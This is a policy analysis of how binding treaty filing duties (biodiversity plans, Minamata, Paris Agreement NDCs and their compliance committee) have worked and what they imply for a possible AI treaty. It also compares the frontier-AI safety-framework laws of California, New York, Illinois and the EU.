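The secretariat acknowledges that it can't attribute all the changes it observed to action since 2022, and that it is too early to see effects on nature. It also doesn't compare individual Parties. The report therefore can't show whether a country with a new plan did more than it would have done without one. A better test would compare the later budgets and laws of countries that had filed plans with those of similar countries that had not, or compare countries with costed plans to those with uncosted ones.

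The earlier round of biodiversity plans gives little reason for optimism. Most Parties had plans, but by 2020 they had not fully met any of the twenty Aichi targets. Under the Minamata Convention, even the amount of mercury in use would be poor evidence of whether the plans work, because gold prices have risen steeply since the treaty came into force in 2017, which draws more people into gold mining regardless of their government's plan.

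### Money, ministries and neglected plans

Governments disagree about why they carry out so little of their plans. Juliette Landry, a biodiversity researcher at the French think tank IDDRI, told Dialogue Earth in *World falling short on its commitments to nature* that developing countries tend to blame rich countries for not paying what they promised. Others point to poor coordination between ministries or weak technical capacity.

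Developed countries had promised developing countries at least $20 billion a year by 2025 and did not deliver it. But lack of money can't fully explain the slow progress. Governments rated their subsidy targets among the least on track, even though removing a harmful subsidy saves public money, at least before any compensation.

Environment ministries tend to write the plans, but finance, farming or fisheries ministries usually control subsidies. The other targets furthest behind, such as those on business disclosure and sustainable consumption, also need action from outside the environment ministry. A plan probably has a better chance if it has cabinet approval and a budget, because other ministries then have some reason to follow it. The secretariat hasn't tested this, though, and the gap between the groups of targets is not very large. Even for protected areas, which environment ministries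 often control, governments rated half of their targets as behind.

The Parties' response at Yerevan was fairly mild. Their 2022 decision required the review to be "facilitative, non-intrusive and non-punitive", and said Parties "may" take its outcome into account when they next revise their plans. The outcome of the Paris stocktake, by contrast, must inform later national action. Individual peer reviews under the biodiversity convention are voluntary, and the pilot phase covered only Montenegro, Sri Lanka and Uganda.

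Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the conference noted "with deep concern" that Parties would miss the 2030 targets unless they rapidly sped up their work, and urged them to raise their ambition where there were gaps. Xinhua's *Yerevan Pathway charts course for biodiversity action, but challenges remain* (2026) reports that the conference also adopted the Yerevan Pathway, a list of priorities that sets no new targets but asks for national targets to cover more of the existing ones. Donors and funds announced almost $2 billion in new money around the conference, about a tenth of what developed countries had promised per year. The conference next meets in 2028, two years before the deadline.

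### Minamata's trigger and annex as a pattern for AI

The model clause for AI would require a plan from every Party, although only a few countries have companies that train frontier models. The others would have little to put in a plan, and writing one would add to the reporting burden that already delays biodiversity plans. A trigger like Minamata's would require plans only from countries where such training takes place. A missing plan would then be a warning sign rather than the usual result of an overstretched ministry.

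But under Minamata each Party decides whether its mining is more than insignificant, and the treaty doesn't define the phrase. If an AI treaty used the same test, a government that hosted one large AI developer could decide that this was insignificant and have no further obligations. The treaty could instead use a test that outsiders can check, such as whether any company in the country has trained a model using more than a stated amount of computing power, though someone would have to keep that threshold up to date.

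Location is another difficulty. A gold mine is in one country, but an AI company may have its headquarters in one state, train its models in a second and sell access to them in a hundred others. If the trigger depended only on where the company trained the model, a developer could move its training to a state outside the treaty. If it depended only on the headquarters, the state with the data centre would have no duty, even though its inspectors could visit the site most easily. A treaty could count both locations, though this would duplicate some work.

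Three years to write a plan would be far too long for AI. If a country's first developer crossed the threshold in 2028, the country's plan would not be due until 2031, and the company might have released several generations of models by then. The list of four mining practices could also be a model for naming particular dangerous practices in an AI treaty.

Annex C would be easier to copy. If states had to include reduction targets, a baseline estimate and a schedule, a state that wrote only that it "will address risks from AI as appropriate" would plainly break that duty. For AI, the baseline could be a list of the developers and large models in the country, and the schedule could give the date by which each testing rule takes effect. Many other items in the annex ask only for "strategies", which an uninterested government can supply in a paragraph each, so an AI annex would do better to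 rely on items that a reader can check.

The weaknesses in the biodiversity plans suggest also requiring a government to state who approved its policy, which agency is responsible for each part, and how much money and how many staff that agency has. Nobody has shown that providing this information makes a government carry out its plan. But providing it takes very little effort, and a journalist could compare the promised number of testers with the number the agency had hired a year later.

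Parties to Minamata can also amend an annex without a new round of ratifications, because an amendment ordinarily binds a Party unless it objects within a year. Under the same procedure, parties to an AI treaty could add an item to an annex when a new danger appeared. Some governments would see this as a reason not to join. Minamata accommodates them by letting a Party declare, when it joins, that no annex amendment will bind it without its express consent.

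## Late, missing and empty submissions

The duty to file is the strictest part of the Paris Agreement, yet most Parties file late. Their third round of climate pledges (NDCs) was due by 10 February 2025. In *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, Dunne (2025) counted 13 of 195 Parties that filed on time. The others produced 83 per cent of global emissions.

Other counts of on-time submissions are slightly higher. IISD's *15 of 195 parties to Paris Agreement meet deadline* (2025) has two more, and the compliance committee's later figures imply 18, which is still fewer than one Party in ten.

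| Date | Parties with a new NDC | Share of all Parties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 13 | 7% |
| 4 April 2025 | 24 | 12% |
| 18 July 2025 | 32 | 16% |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | 33% |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | 66% |
| 27 March 2026 | 139 | 72% |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 | 77% |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | 86% |

The shares from March 2026 on are out of 194 Parties, because the United States, which had filed on time, left the Agreement that January. The last figure comes from a COP31 draft text, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The conference never adopted the text, as the UN climate chief Simon Stiell confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), but the figure is only a count of filings. By that count, 27 Parties were more than 21 months late.

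### Why the deadline slipped

The previous round began no better. Only five Parties met the February 2020 deadline, though the others soon had the pandemic as an excuse. In 2025 the large emitters gave various reasons for filing late. EU officials said their legislative process made the date "basically impossible". Australia wanted to wait until after its election. Unnamed Indian officials said they were in "no hurry" and that their NDC would reflect India's disappointment with the climate finance agreed in 2024, so India's delay was also a protest.

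Four days before the deadline, Stiell said it made sense for governments to take "a bit more time" if this improved their plans, and asked for the plans by September at the latest. *NDCs*, an article by the climate think tank E3G, argues that this informal extension weakened accountability and reduced the pressure on major emitters. It also blames the EU's hesitation for delays elsewhere.

Pledges are due at least nine months before the annual conference so that the secretariat can add them up and governments can discuss the total. Because so many Parties were late, the secretariat's 2025 synthesis covered only about 30 per cent of global emissions, and governments met in Belém that November without a full total to discuss.

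### Reports came in on time more often

Parties must also report on their emissions and progress every two years. The first of these biennial transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose, so the deadline applied to 120 Parties. About 72 of them met it and eleven more had filed by early April 2025, according to figures in UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). The other 37 still owed at least one required part. Of these, 30 had sent no emissions inventory, and 33 had sent no information for tracking progress on their NDCs.

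By July 2026, 105 of the 119 remaining Parties with a firm deadline had submitted everything, and 28 of the exempt countries had reported too.

About 60 per cent of Parties with a firm deadline reported on time, compared with fewer than 10 per cent for NDCs. This is probably because officials can compile a report from data they already collect, whereas a new target needs a decision from ministers who may disagree. The same difference could appear under an AI treaty, where a country's list of the large models trained there would probably arrive sooner than its policy on them.

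### What the compliance committee may take up

The committee has twelve members, two from each of the UN's five regions and one each from the small island states and the least developed countries. It can open a case on its own initiative when a Party has not:

- submitted or maintained an NDC
- filed a mandatory report
- taken part in the session where other governments question it about its progress
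- sent its forecast of climate finance, if it is a developed country

Each of these questions has a yes-or-no answer. A Party can also refer itself to the committee. If a Party's report contains "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules, the committee may look into them only with that Party's consent. In July 2026, its members were still working out what "significant and persistent" means.

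The rules that the Parties adopted in 2018 do not let the committee consider the content of NDCs in these cases. A committee that could find a target too low would in effect be setting targets, which the United States, China and India had refused to accept at Paris. Christina Voigt, one of the committee's two chairs, advocates a strict legal test of ambition, but the committee has no power to apply it.

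In April 2025 the committee opened 171 cases over missing NDCs and 37 over missing reports. It did not open cases against six Parties that filed their NDCs late but before the meeting ended, so in practice Parties had almost two extra months. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) gives a total of 208 cases, which exceeds the number of Parties because some had two.

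The committee wrote to each government, asked for an explanation by 22 September 2025, and reminded them that it could not change the original deadlines. Many governments replied that they were short of money or had received funds late. Others mentioned missing emissions data, slow recruitment, long approval procedures and changes of government, and a few cited armed conflict. The committee began preparing a guide to the help available and offered to put governments in touch with funding bodies. It held its own consultations by video because it had no money to hold them in person.

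### The dispute over naming

The number of Parties that had sent no reply fell from more than 45 in October 2025 to 28 in March 2026 and 12 in July. UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) records that in March members disagreed about whether to name the silent Parties in their next public report and postponed the decision. UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) records that they disagreed again in July. They decided to invite the 12 Parties to a consultation in September and then, depending on the responses, discuss whether to name them in the annual report. UNFCCC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) lists the cases and the annual report for the meeting of 1–4 September.

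Naming would reveal less than one might expect from such a long argument. Anyone can already compare the registry with a list of Parties and see who has not filed. Naming would add only which governments have ignored the committee's letters. Members who oppose it may fear that it would look like a punishment, which the committee's mandate forbids, or that it would embarrass governments in the middle of a war. But if publicity is the main way of holding Parties to account under the Agreement, a committee that hesitates to publish twelve names gives up most of its influence.

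An AI treaty could avoid the dispute by having its secretariat automatically publish a list of missing policies and unanswered letters after each deadline, so that no committee would have to vote on whether to embarrass a country.

### How an old plan counts as a current one

In July 2026 the committee found that all 194 Parties had "maintained" an NDC, although 45 of them had not submitted the new one they owed. Submitting a new NDC and maintaining one are separate duties. In UNFCCC's *Report of the 13th meeting* (2025), the committee agreed that a Party maintains an NDC if it has one in the registry that applies at the time of the meeting. Many NDCs from earlier rounds run until 2030, so they still meet this test.

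A Party whose old NDC ends in 2030 could therefore submit nothing in the 2025 round and still be maintaining an NDC until the end of 2030. It would breach the duty to submit a new one, but its record would have no gap. The committee did find a gap in one Party's record in March 2026, and that Party had filed a new NDC by July.

This reading makes sense for climate, because a 2030 emissions limit remains useful in 2026. But an AI policy could remain formally in force long after developers stop making the kind of model it covers.

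### Recognising a pro forma submission

A pro forma submission meets the filing duty but commits its author to little or nothing. The compliance committee is poorly equipped to identify one. Its members agreed that a new NDC must date from after the first global stocktake, which ended on 13 December 2023, but they disagreed on what makes an NDC "successive". Some thought it needs a later end date than the previous one. Others thought it could go further in another way, or need only follow the five-year cycle and take account of the stocktake. A government that resubmitted its old plan with a new date would pass the only test the whole committee accepts.

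Since the committee cannot examine content, outsiders have to apply the World Court's rule against merely formal filing, and they can ask several questions.

| Question | Sign of an empty plan | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone show by a certain date that the government had failed? | No numbers, dates or named measures | None, for a government able to choose its own measures |
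| Does the plan require anything new? | Current policies already meet the target | The country adopted strong policies early |
| Did the government supply the required information? | "Not applicable" under most headings | The plan covers only adaptation projects |
| Does anyone with power support it? | No cabinet approval, budget or responsible agency | The government approves budgets separately |

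The first question is the most useful. A pledge to cut emissions by 1 per cent is weak but not empty, because a government can fail to keep it.

The American NDC of December 2024 shows why political support matters. It had a detailed target and would easily pass the other tests, but the outgoing administration filed it weeks before President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. A news agency report carried by TerraDaily in September 2025 described the plan as largely symbolic.

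China's pledge is a harder case. In September 2025 it announced a cut of 7–10 per cent below its peak emissions by 2035, but E3G notes that China did not disclose the peak year. If emissions peaked at 15 billion tonnes, the pledge would allow 13.5 to 13.95 billion. If they peaked at 14 billion, it would allow 12.6 to 13.02 billion. The unknown peak therefore makes more difference than the choice between 7 and 10 per cent. Still, the pledge commits China to emit less than it did at its peak, so it is incomplete but not pro forma.

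Completely empty NDCs are probably uncommon. Most of the early filers in the secretariat's synthesis gave the required information, though the last to file may well have included less in their plans. Under the Paris Agreement, lateness and weak targets have so far been bigger problems than empty documents. An AI treaty would start with less protection against empty submissions, because the model clause doesn't list the information governments must submit and governments have no previous policies to improve on.

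### Does the filing duty have any force?

One reading of this record is that patient help improves compliance. C2ES's *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026) argues that the committee has "increased compliance significantly through the facilitative process". Of the 171 Parties with open cases in April 2025, 126 had filed by July 2026. Governments that had been silent also began to answer letters, and very few seem to have disputed that they owed an NDC.

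Judging by the dates, the committee deserves less credit. Only eight of the 171 filed in the three and a half months after it opened their cases. Another 33 filed by the start of October, when the UN Secretary-General had just held a climate summit and the secretariat was closing its synthesis. More than 60 Parties filed in the last three months of 2025, around the Belém conference, but only 11 in the three months after that. Governments seem to have filed when other governments were about to notice, as they did before the biodiversity review in Yerevan.

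The consultations also produced little. Four Parties consulted the committee in autumn 2025, and only one had filed by the following July. The governments that asked for a consultation probably had the most serious problems, so this isn't a fair test of the committee's help.

The duty still has some force. Around 190 countries told the UNFCCC that they intended to file in 2025, and governments that missed the deadline mostly made excuses instead of denying the obligation. H.L.A. Hart would have seen this as evidence that officials regard the rule as law. The filing rate for NDCs, 86 per cent after 21 months, is also higher than the 58 per cent that Carbon Brief counted two years after the deadline for biodiversity plans, which was only a request. But biodiversity plans are longer and harder to write, so bindingness may explain only part of the difference.

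The evidence suggests only that the duty to file has some force, since most governments eventually comply, and that the deadline has very little. The next tests will be the second transparency reports, due on 31 December 2026, and the next NDCs, due on 11 February 2030.

### Twenty-one months in AI

A 21-month delay does limited damage to a climate plan that runs to 2035, because officials can still count emissions the same way and a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect as before.

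AI models change much faster. In March 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, estimated that the length of software tasks agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. The best model then succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. At a doubling every seven months, that task length would reach eight hours, a full working day, after 21 months. METR also saw signs that the pace had sped up to a doubling every four months, which would bring the length to about 38 hours, roughly a working week, over the same period.

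Task length is only one measure of ability, and it is a poor direct measure of danger. But a government needs different safeguards for a tool that can work alone for a week than for one that can work alone for an hour. For example, testers who check only a model's individual answers could miss harm that develops over many steps.

A late policy may also be out of date when a government files it. In the invented example of a compute threshold, the computing power needed to train a dangerous model fell by two-thirds each year, from 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2027 to about 2.9 × 10²⁵ after 21 months. If a government drafted its policy on time with a threshold of 10²⁶, then took 21 months to approve it, the threshold would be more than three times too high at filing. If the government waited the full five years for its next policy, the threshold would be about 120 times too high.

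### What faster updates would ask of small states

A shorter cycle, the obvious remedy, would be hard to review, because Paris reviewers already struggle with a two-year one. By mid-November 2026 they had completed 112 expert reviews of the first transparency reports, about 58 a year. Only 80 Parties had taken part in the questioning by other governments, and the second reports were due six weeks later. At that pace, reviewing one year's AI policies from 194 states would take more than three years.

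Writing the policies would be a burden too. A small state might have one official who covers AI along with telecommunications and data protection. That official would have to draft the policy, consult other ministries and get it through cabinet, then start again a few months later. Problems that governments reported to the compliance committee, such as slow approvals and staff changes, would recur every year. Many small states would copy last year's text, so a shorter cycle could easily produce more pro forma submissions.

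Alternatively, a treaty could require updates after a specified event rather than on a fixed date. The choice of event matters a great deal for small states. If a Party had to update within 90 days of a company in its country starting to train a model above a threshold, a state with no such companies would not have to update. But if every Party had to update whenever any model anywhere showed a new dangerous ability, 194 governments would have to act at once, including those with no developers to regulate.

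Events are also harder to check than dates such as 10 February 2025, because only the developer may know when it has crossed a compute threshold. Small states would need a rule requiring companies to notify them, and someone able to understand the notices. They could share that work through a regional body, or rely on technical alerts from the treaty's secretariat.

Ninety days would still be too short for governments that need cabinet approval for every change. A cabinet could avoid this problem by approving the policy once and letting an agency revise the numbers in it. For a state without frontier developers, a one-page annual confirmation that it still has none might be enough. It would take an afternoon to write, and other governments could check it against public information about where companies build large data centres.

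## Laws that make AI developers write and publish safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a developer states how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. Each company could choose what to put in its framework, much as states choose what to put in their NDCs, and no law required the companies to keep their promise.

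California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require AI developers' safety frameworks or rely heavily on them. These laws are the closest thing so far to a working test of the hybrid design for AI, though they bind companies rather than national governments.

California's SB 53 is the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the new bill "much narrower". The bill's supporters settled mainly for a duty to publish instead of a general duty of care.

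### Four laws side by side

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat most of the text of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The EU's AI Act instead obliges companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most advanced models. The details are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign.

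| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before | Same | Same | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations; no minimum revenue |
| What it must cover | Ten topics | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten | Risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts, responsibilities, updates |
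| Must the developer follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to do so |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | None of the framework; outside testing of models, with exceptions |
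| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, even if the developer is based elsewhere, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but the guide cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Another law firm's guide, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), concludes that the three states have in effect set a national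 standard.

California partly addresses the problem of fixed thresholds becoming outdated. From 2027, its technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions, although the legislature doesn't have to act on the advice.

Developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold don't need a framework, but they must still report serious incidents and publish a short report on each new model. The penalty clauses in all three states cover only "large" developers, so a smaller company could ignore these duties without facing the fines in the table.

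### What a framework has to contain

The ten topics include how the developer decides a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, whether it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The laws concentrate on "catastrophic" risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

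These laws require much more of a developer than the model clause for AI requires of a state, since a one-line framework would plainly leave out most of the required topics. But a developer could still write very little about each topic. California requires it to describe how it "approaches" outside testing, and a sentence such as "We consult independent experts where appropriate" might be enough. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" outside testing, so its attorney general would have a better argument that such a sentence is inadequate.

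The Code is stricter about what a framework must contain. A signatory must sort each main risk into measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. The signatory must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The signatory still decides what is acceptable, but it must justify its criteria.

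The EU gives its regulator more information than the American states give theirs, but gives the public less. Signatories must let the Commission's AI Office see their full frameworks within five business days of approving them, but have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In the three states, developers must publish their frameworks on their websites. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain what kind of material they removed and why.

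The rules on incidents differ by more than their deadlines. If a thief copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and all anyone needs to run it, a signatory of the Code would have to report the theft within five days, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the American laws, unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. The developer would probably not have to report the theft until someone was hurt, and by then the thief might have used the model for months.

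### A promise the developer can be fined for breaking

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework, so a developer that misses its own safety promise breaks the law, unlike a country that misses its nationally determined contribution (NDC). Failing to comply is a separate ground for a penalty, and New York and Illinois have the same rule.

For example, a company might promise in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. If it skips this test, the attorney general needs to prove only that the company made the promise and released the model without the test. The company is liable even if the model turned out to be safe or the company tried hard to find testers. The law thus turns a firmly worded promise into what treaty law calls an obligation of result.

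However, the developer can change the promise. All three states require it to review its framework every year, but none requires the new version to be at least as strong as the old one. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. A company that expects to miss a promise could therefore remove it first and explain why a few weeks later. The Code makes this harder in theory, because a framework must always be at least "state-of-the-art" and the AI Office receives a list of changes and the reasons for them.

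A signatory that ignored its framework would break the Code, but the Commission uses fines to enforce the AI Act, not the Code. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The Act requires the Commission to take promises made in the Code into account when it sets a fine, so breaking a framework could still be expensive. Companies can also decline to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code and notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the list and must show that they comply with the Act in other ways.

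Penalties in the United States are small relative to the revenue of the largest companies. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty, about every 26 minutes. A 3 per cent fine under the AI Act would be about $600 million for the same company. California's limit applies to each violation, and SB 53 doesn't define how to count them, so a company that broke one promise in several releases might be fined several times. But the public embarrassment of losing such a case would probably hurt the company more than the penalty.

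Only the state attorneys general can sue for these penalties, which is one reason the nonprofits that sued five developers in November 2026 relied on a different California statute.

### What developers have published so far

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. By March 2025, shortly after the deadline they had accepted, twelve had published a framework, though xAI's was still a draft. No law required them to publish one. That 60 per cent rate is much better than states managed with their 2025 NDCs, but the companies had volunteered, and most of the biggest already had a framework or were writing one.

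In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published an assessment of these twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or said at what point they would pause development.

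The researchers graded documents, and a developer may do more or less than it writes down, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for much stricter AI regulation, graded eight companies in the same month on a wider set of practices, and its best grade was a C+. Both groups want stronger rules, so they may have graded strictly, but a more lenient grader would also have found that the documents lacked the numbers.

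These assessments came out just before SB 53 took effect. They describe what companies wrote voluntarily as the law approached, so they can serve as a baseline for judging the law but not as evidence of its effect.

### Frameworks that became weaker

Two leading developers have loosened important promises. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. It also removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, from the framework's list of tracked dangers.

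Anthropic went further in February 2026. In its earlier framework, it had promised not to train more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Under the new version, it promised to delay development only if it was leading the field and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The company argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful competitors carried on. Although the revision weakened the limits on development, it strengthened disclosure by committing Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

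SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, and it did not stop this. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate document to comply with the California law, and described its older framework as its voluntary policy. Keeping two documents is sensible if the law covers only some of the risks a company cares about, but it also lets a developer put the promises it can be fined for breaking in one document and its more ambitious promises in another. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits this practice a little, because it applies to anything a developer says on the subject, except statements made reasonably and in good faith.

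### The first complaints

Before the laws took effect, critics could do little except complain in public. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published safety information about it only weeks later. Google maintained that it had kept its commitments. SB 53 now requires a developer to publish its report on a new model no later than the day it releases the model.

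In February 2026 The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards for such a model in case it acted against OpenAI's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

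The dispute shows how much depends on the wording. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, so a judge might hold the ambiguity against the company. But judges tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would help OpenAI. The group cannot sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can.

Outsiders will also struggle to find other breaches. In California, incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests. The state's first annual report on incidents is due from 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals. Employees may be a better source, because SB 53 forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

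In the EU, enforcement has mostly meant private talks with companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these technical dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". Since August 2026 the Office has also been able to demand documents, test models, require safeguards and order a company to withdraw a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in the first months will decide whether companies take the Code seriously or treat it as a "voluntary gesture". But if the Office settles problems in private, outsiders won't be able to tell whether companies are taking the Code seriously.

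### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

Congress can override (preempt) state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

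In June 2026 OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common elements of the three state laws and then preempt the states. Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, that Congress could preempt the state laws in a single vote, while a federal agency might need years to develop the tests and train the assessors that the new system depends on. In the meantime developers would be under neither set of rules. A narrower federal law could avoid this gap by leaving each state law in place until its replacement was working.

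OpenAI's plan required a government evaluation before release but did not let the evaluator block a release. Days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had also published a draft bill. New York went ahead without waiting for Congress, and by November 2026 it had opened the register that large developers must join before its law takes effect in January.

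### Do publication duties raise quality?

Supporters of these laws expect companies to write better frameworks when everyone can read and compare them, which is plausible. A developer that has said nothing about internal use of its models now has to write something, and the SaferAI researchers' figure of 52 per cent suggests that companies could improve a great deal just by copying each other.

Nobody has yet shown that these laws improve companies' safety frameworks. The best test would be to score the same companies again on the same criteria and compare the results with those of similar developers that the laws don't cover. That comparison is nearly impossible because the laws cover almost every major developer with users in the United States. A higher score in 2027 could therefore be due to SB 53, the EU's Code, more frightening models or pressure from customers.

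The laws more clearly guarantee a minimum. Eight of the twenty companies had not published a framework by March 2025, and under a voluntary system they faced only criticism. A large frontier developer that does not publish one now breaks California law. The laws also make it easier to notice when a framework is weakened, because the developer must publish the change and a reason for it. Anthropic's revision got a lot of attention for a change in company policy, but Anthropic had announced earlier revisions before any law required it to.

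### Do they reward vague promises?

A law that fines developers for breaking their own safety frameworks can encourage vague promises. For example, one developer might promise outside testers four weeks with every new model before release, then give them three when a competitor announces a launch. Another might promise to "involve third parties where appropriate" and involve nobody. The first has done far more for safety, but it has broken its framework and the second probably has not. States also have an incentive to make empty pledges, but developers have a stronger one because they face fines.

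An annual audit would not remove the incentive. Khan points out that the audits in OpenAI's proposal would test a developer against its own framework, so a vague framework makes the audit easy to pass. The Illinois audit is somewhat broader, since it covers all the duties in the same section of the law, including the ten topics, and the auditor can see the passages the developer removed from the public version. But an Illinois auditor has no power to judge whether the promises are strong enough.

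It is harder to show that the fines have made promises vaguer. OpenAI added its clause about competitors five months before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic attributed its change to competition, so both changes might have happened without any law. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that ambiguity can help a company after a complaint, but not that OpenAI had been vague on purpose. The maximum fine of $1 million may be too small to matter much to the drafters, who may worry more about a public finding that their company broke its own safety rules.

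On present evidence, I think developers have an incentive to be vague, though its size is unknown. New York's words "in detail" and the Code's measurable tiers seem the most promising remedies, because they limit how vague a promise can be while leaving its content to the developer.

### From companies to states

These laws work largely because governments can compel developers, and no authority can compel states in the same way. California's legislature imposed SB 53 on companies without their consent, and the state's attorney general can sue them for civil penalties. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer and order it to withdraw a model. A developer can escape the laws only by giving up customers in some very large markets. A treaty could create a similar authority over states only if the states it would bind agreed, and a state that disliked the result could leave after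 a notice period.

A state also has less control than a company over whether it keeps its promises. A company that promises to test its models can have its own staff run the tests or hire someone who will. A state that makes the same promise depends on private developers, like the hypothetical state that managed to test only seven of ten models. Fining a state for every missed test would punish it for things it could not control, and few governments would join a treaty that imposed such fines.

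Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, so a small office could read every framework closely. A treaty might have almost 200 members, most of which have no such company. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it identifies are in binding law, and outside the EU none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. If such states filed national policies today, most would have to describe strategies and guidance, or promise laws they have not yet passed.

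The evidence on vagueness may not carry over well to states either. A developer has reason to avoid specific promises because it can be fined for breaking them. A state that faced no fine could risk being more specific, as Stern argued about climate targets before Paris, but it would also lose little by ignoring what it wrote. The early NDCs suggest that most governments will at least supply the information a treaty requires.

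## A mandatory national frontier-risk policy

Today's AI safety laws place their duties on developers. Several writers have proposed an agreement between states modeled on the Paris Agreement, but they disagree about what it should make binding.

### Proposals for an AI Paris Agreement

*Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, in the Harvard International Review, makes a cautious case for an AI version of the climate treaty. Governments probably joined the Paris Agreement in large numbers because they could set their own targets, but the same freedom let them make weak pledges and rely on others to do more. They may also avoid criticising one another for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. The article doesn't set out what an AI version would make binding. It supports a broad agreement mainly because it would show that rival states can cooperate, and reports that most experts who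 compare AI with climate would rather have a scientific body like the IPCC than a treaty.

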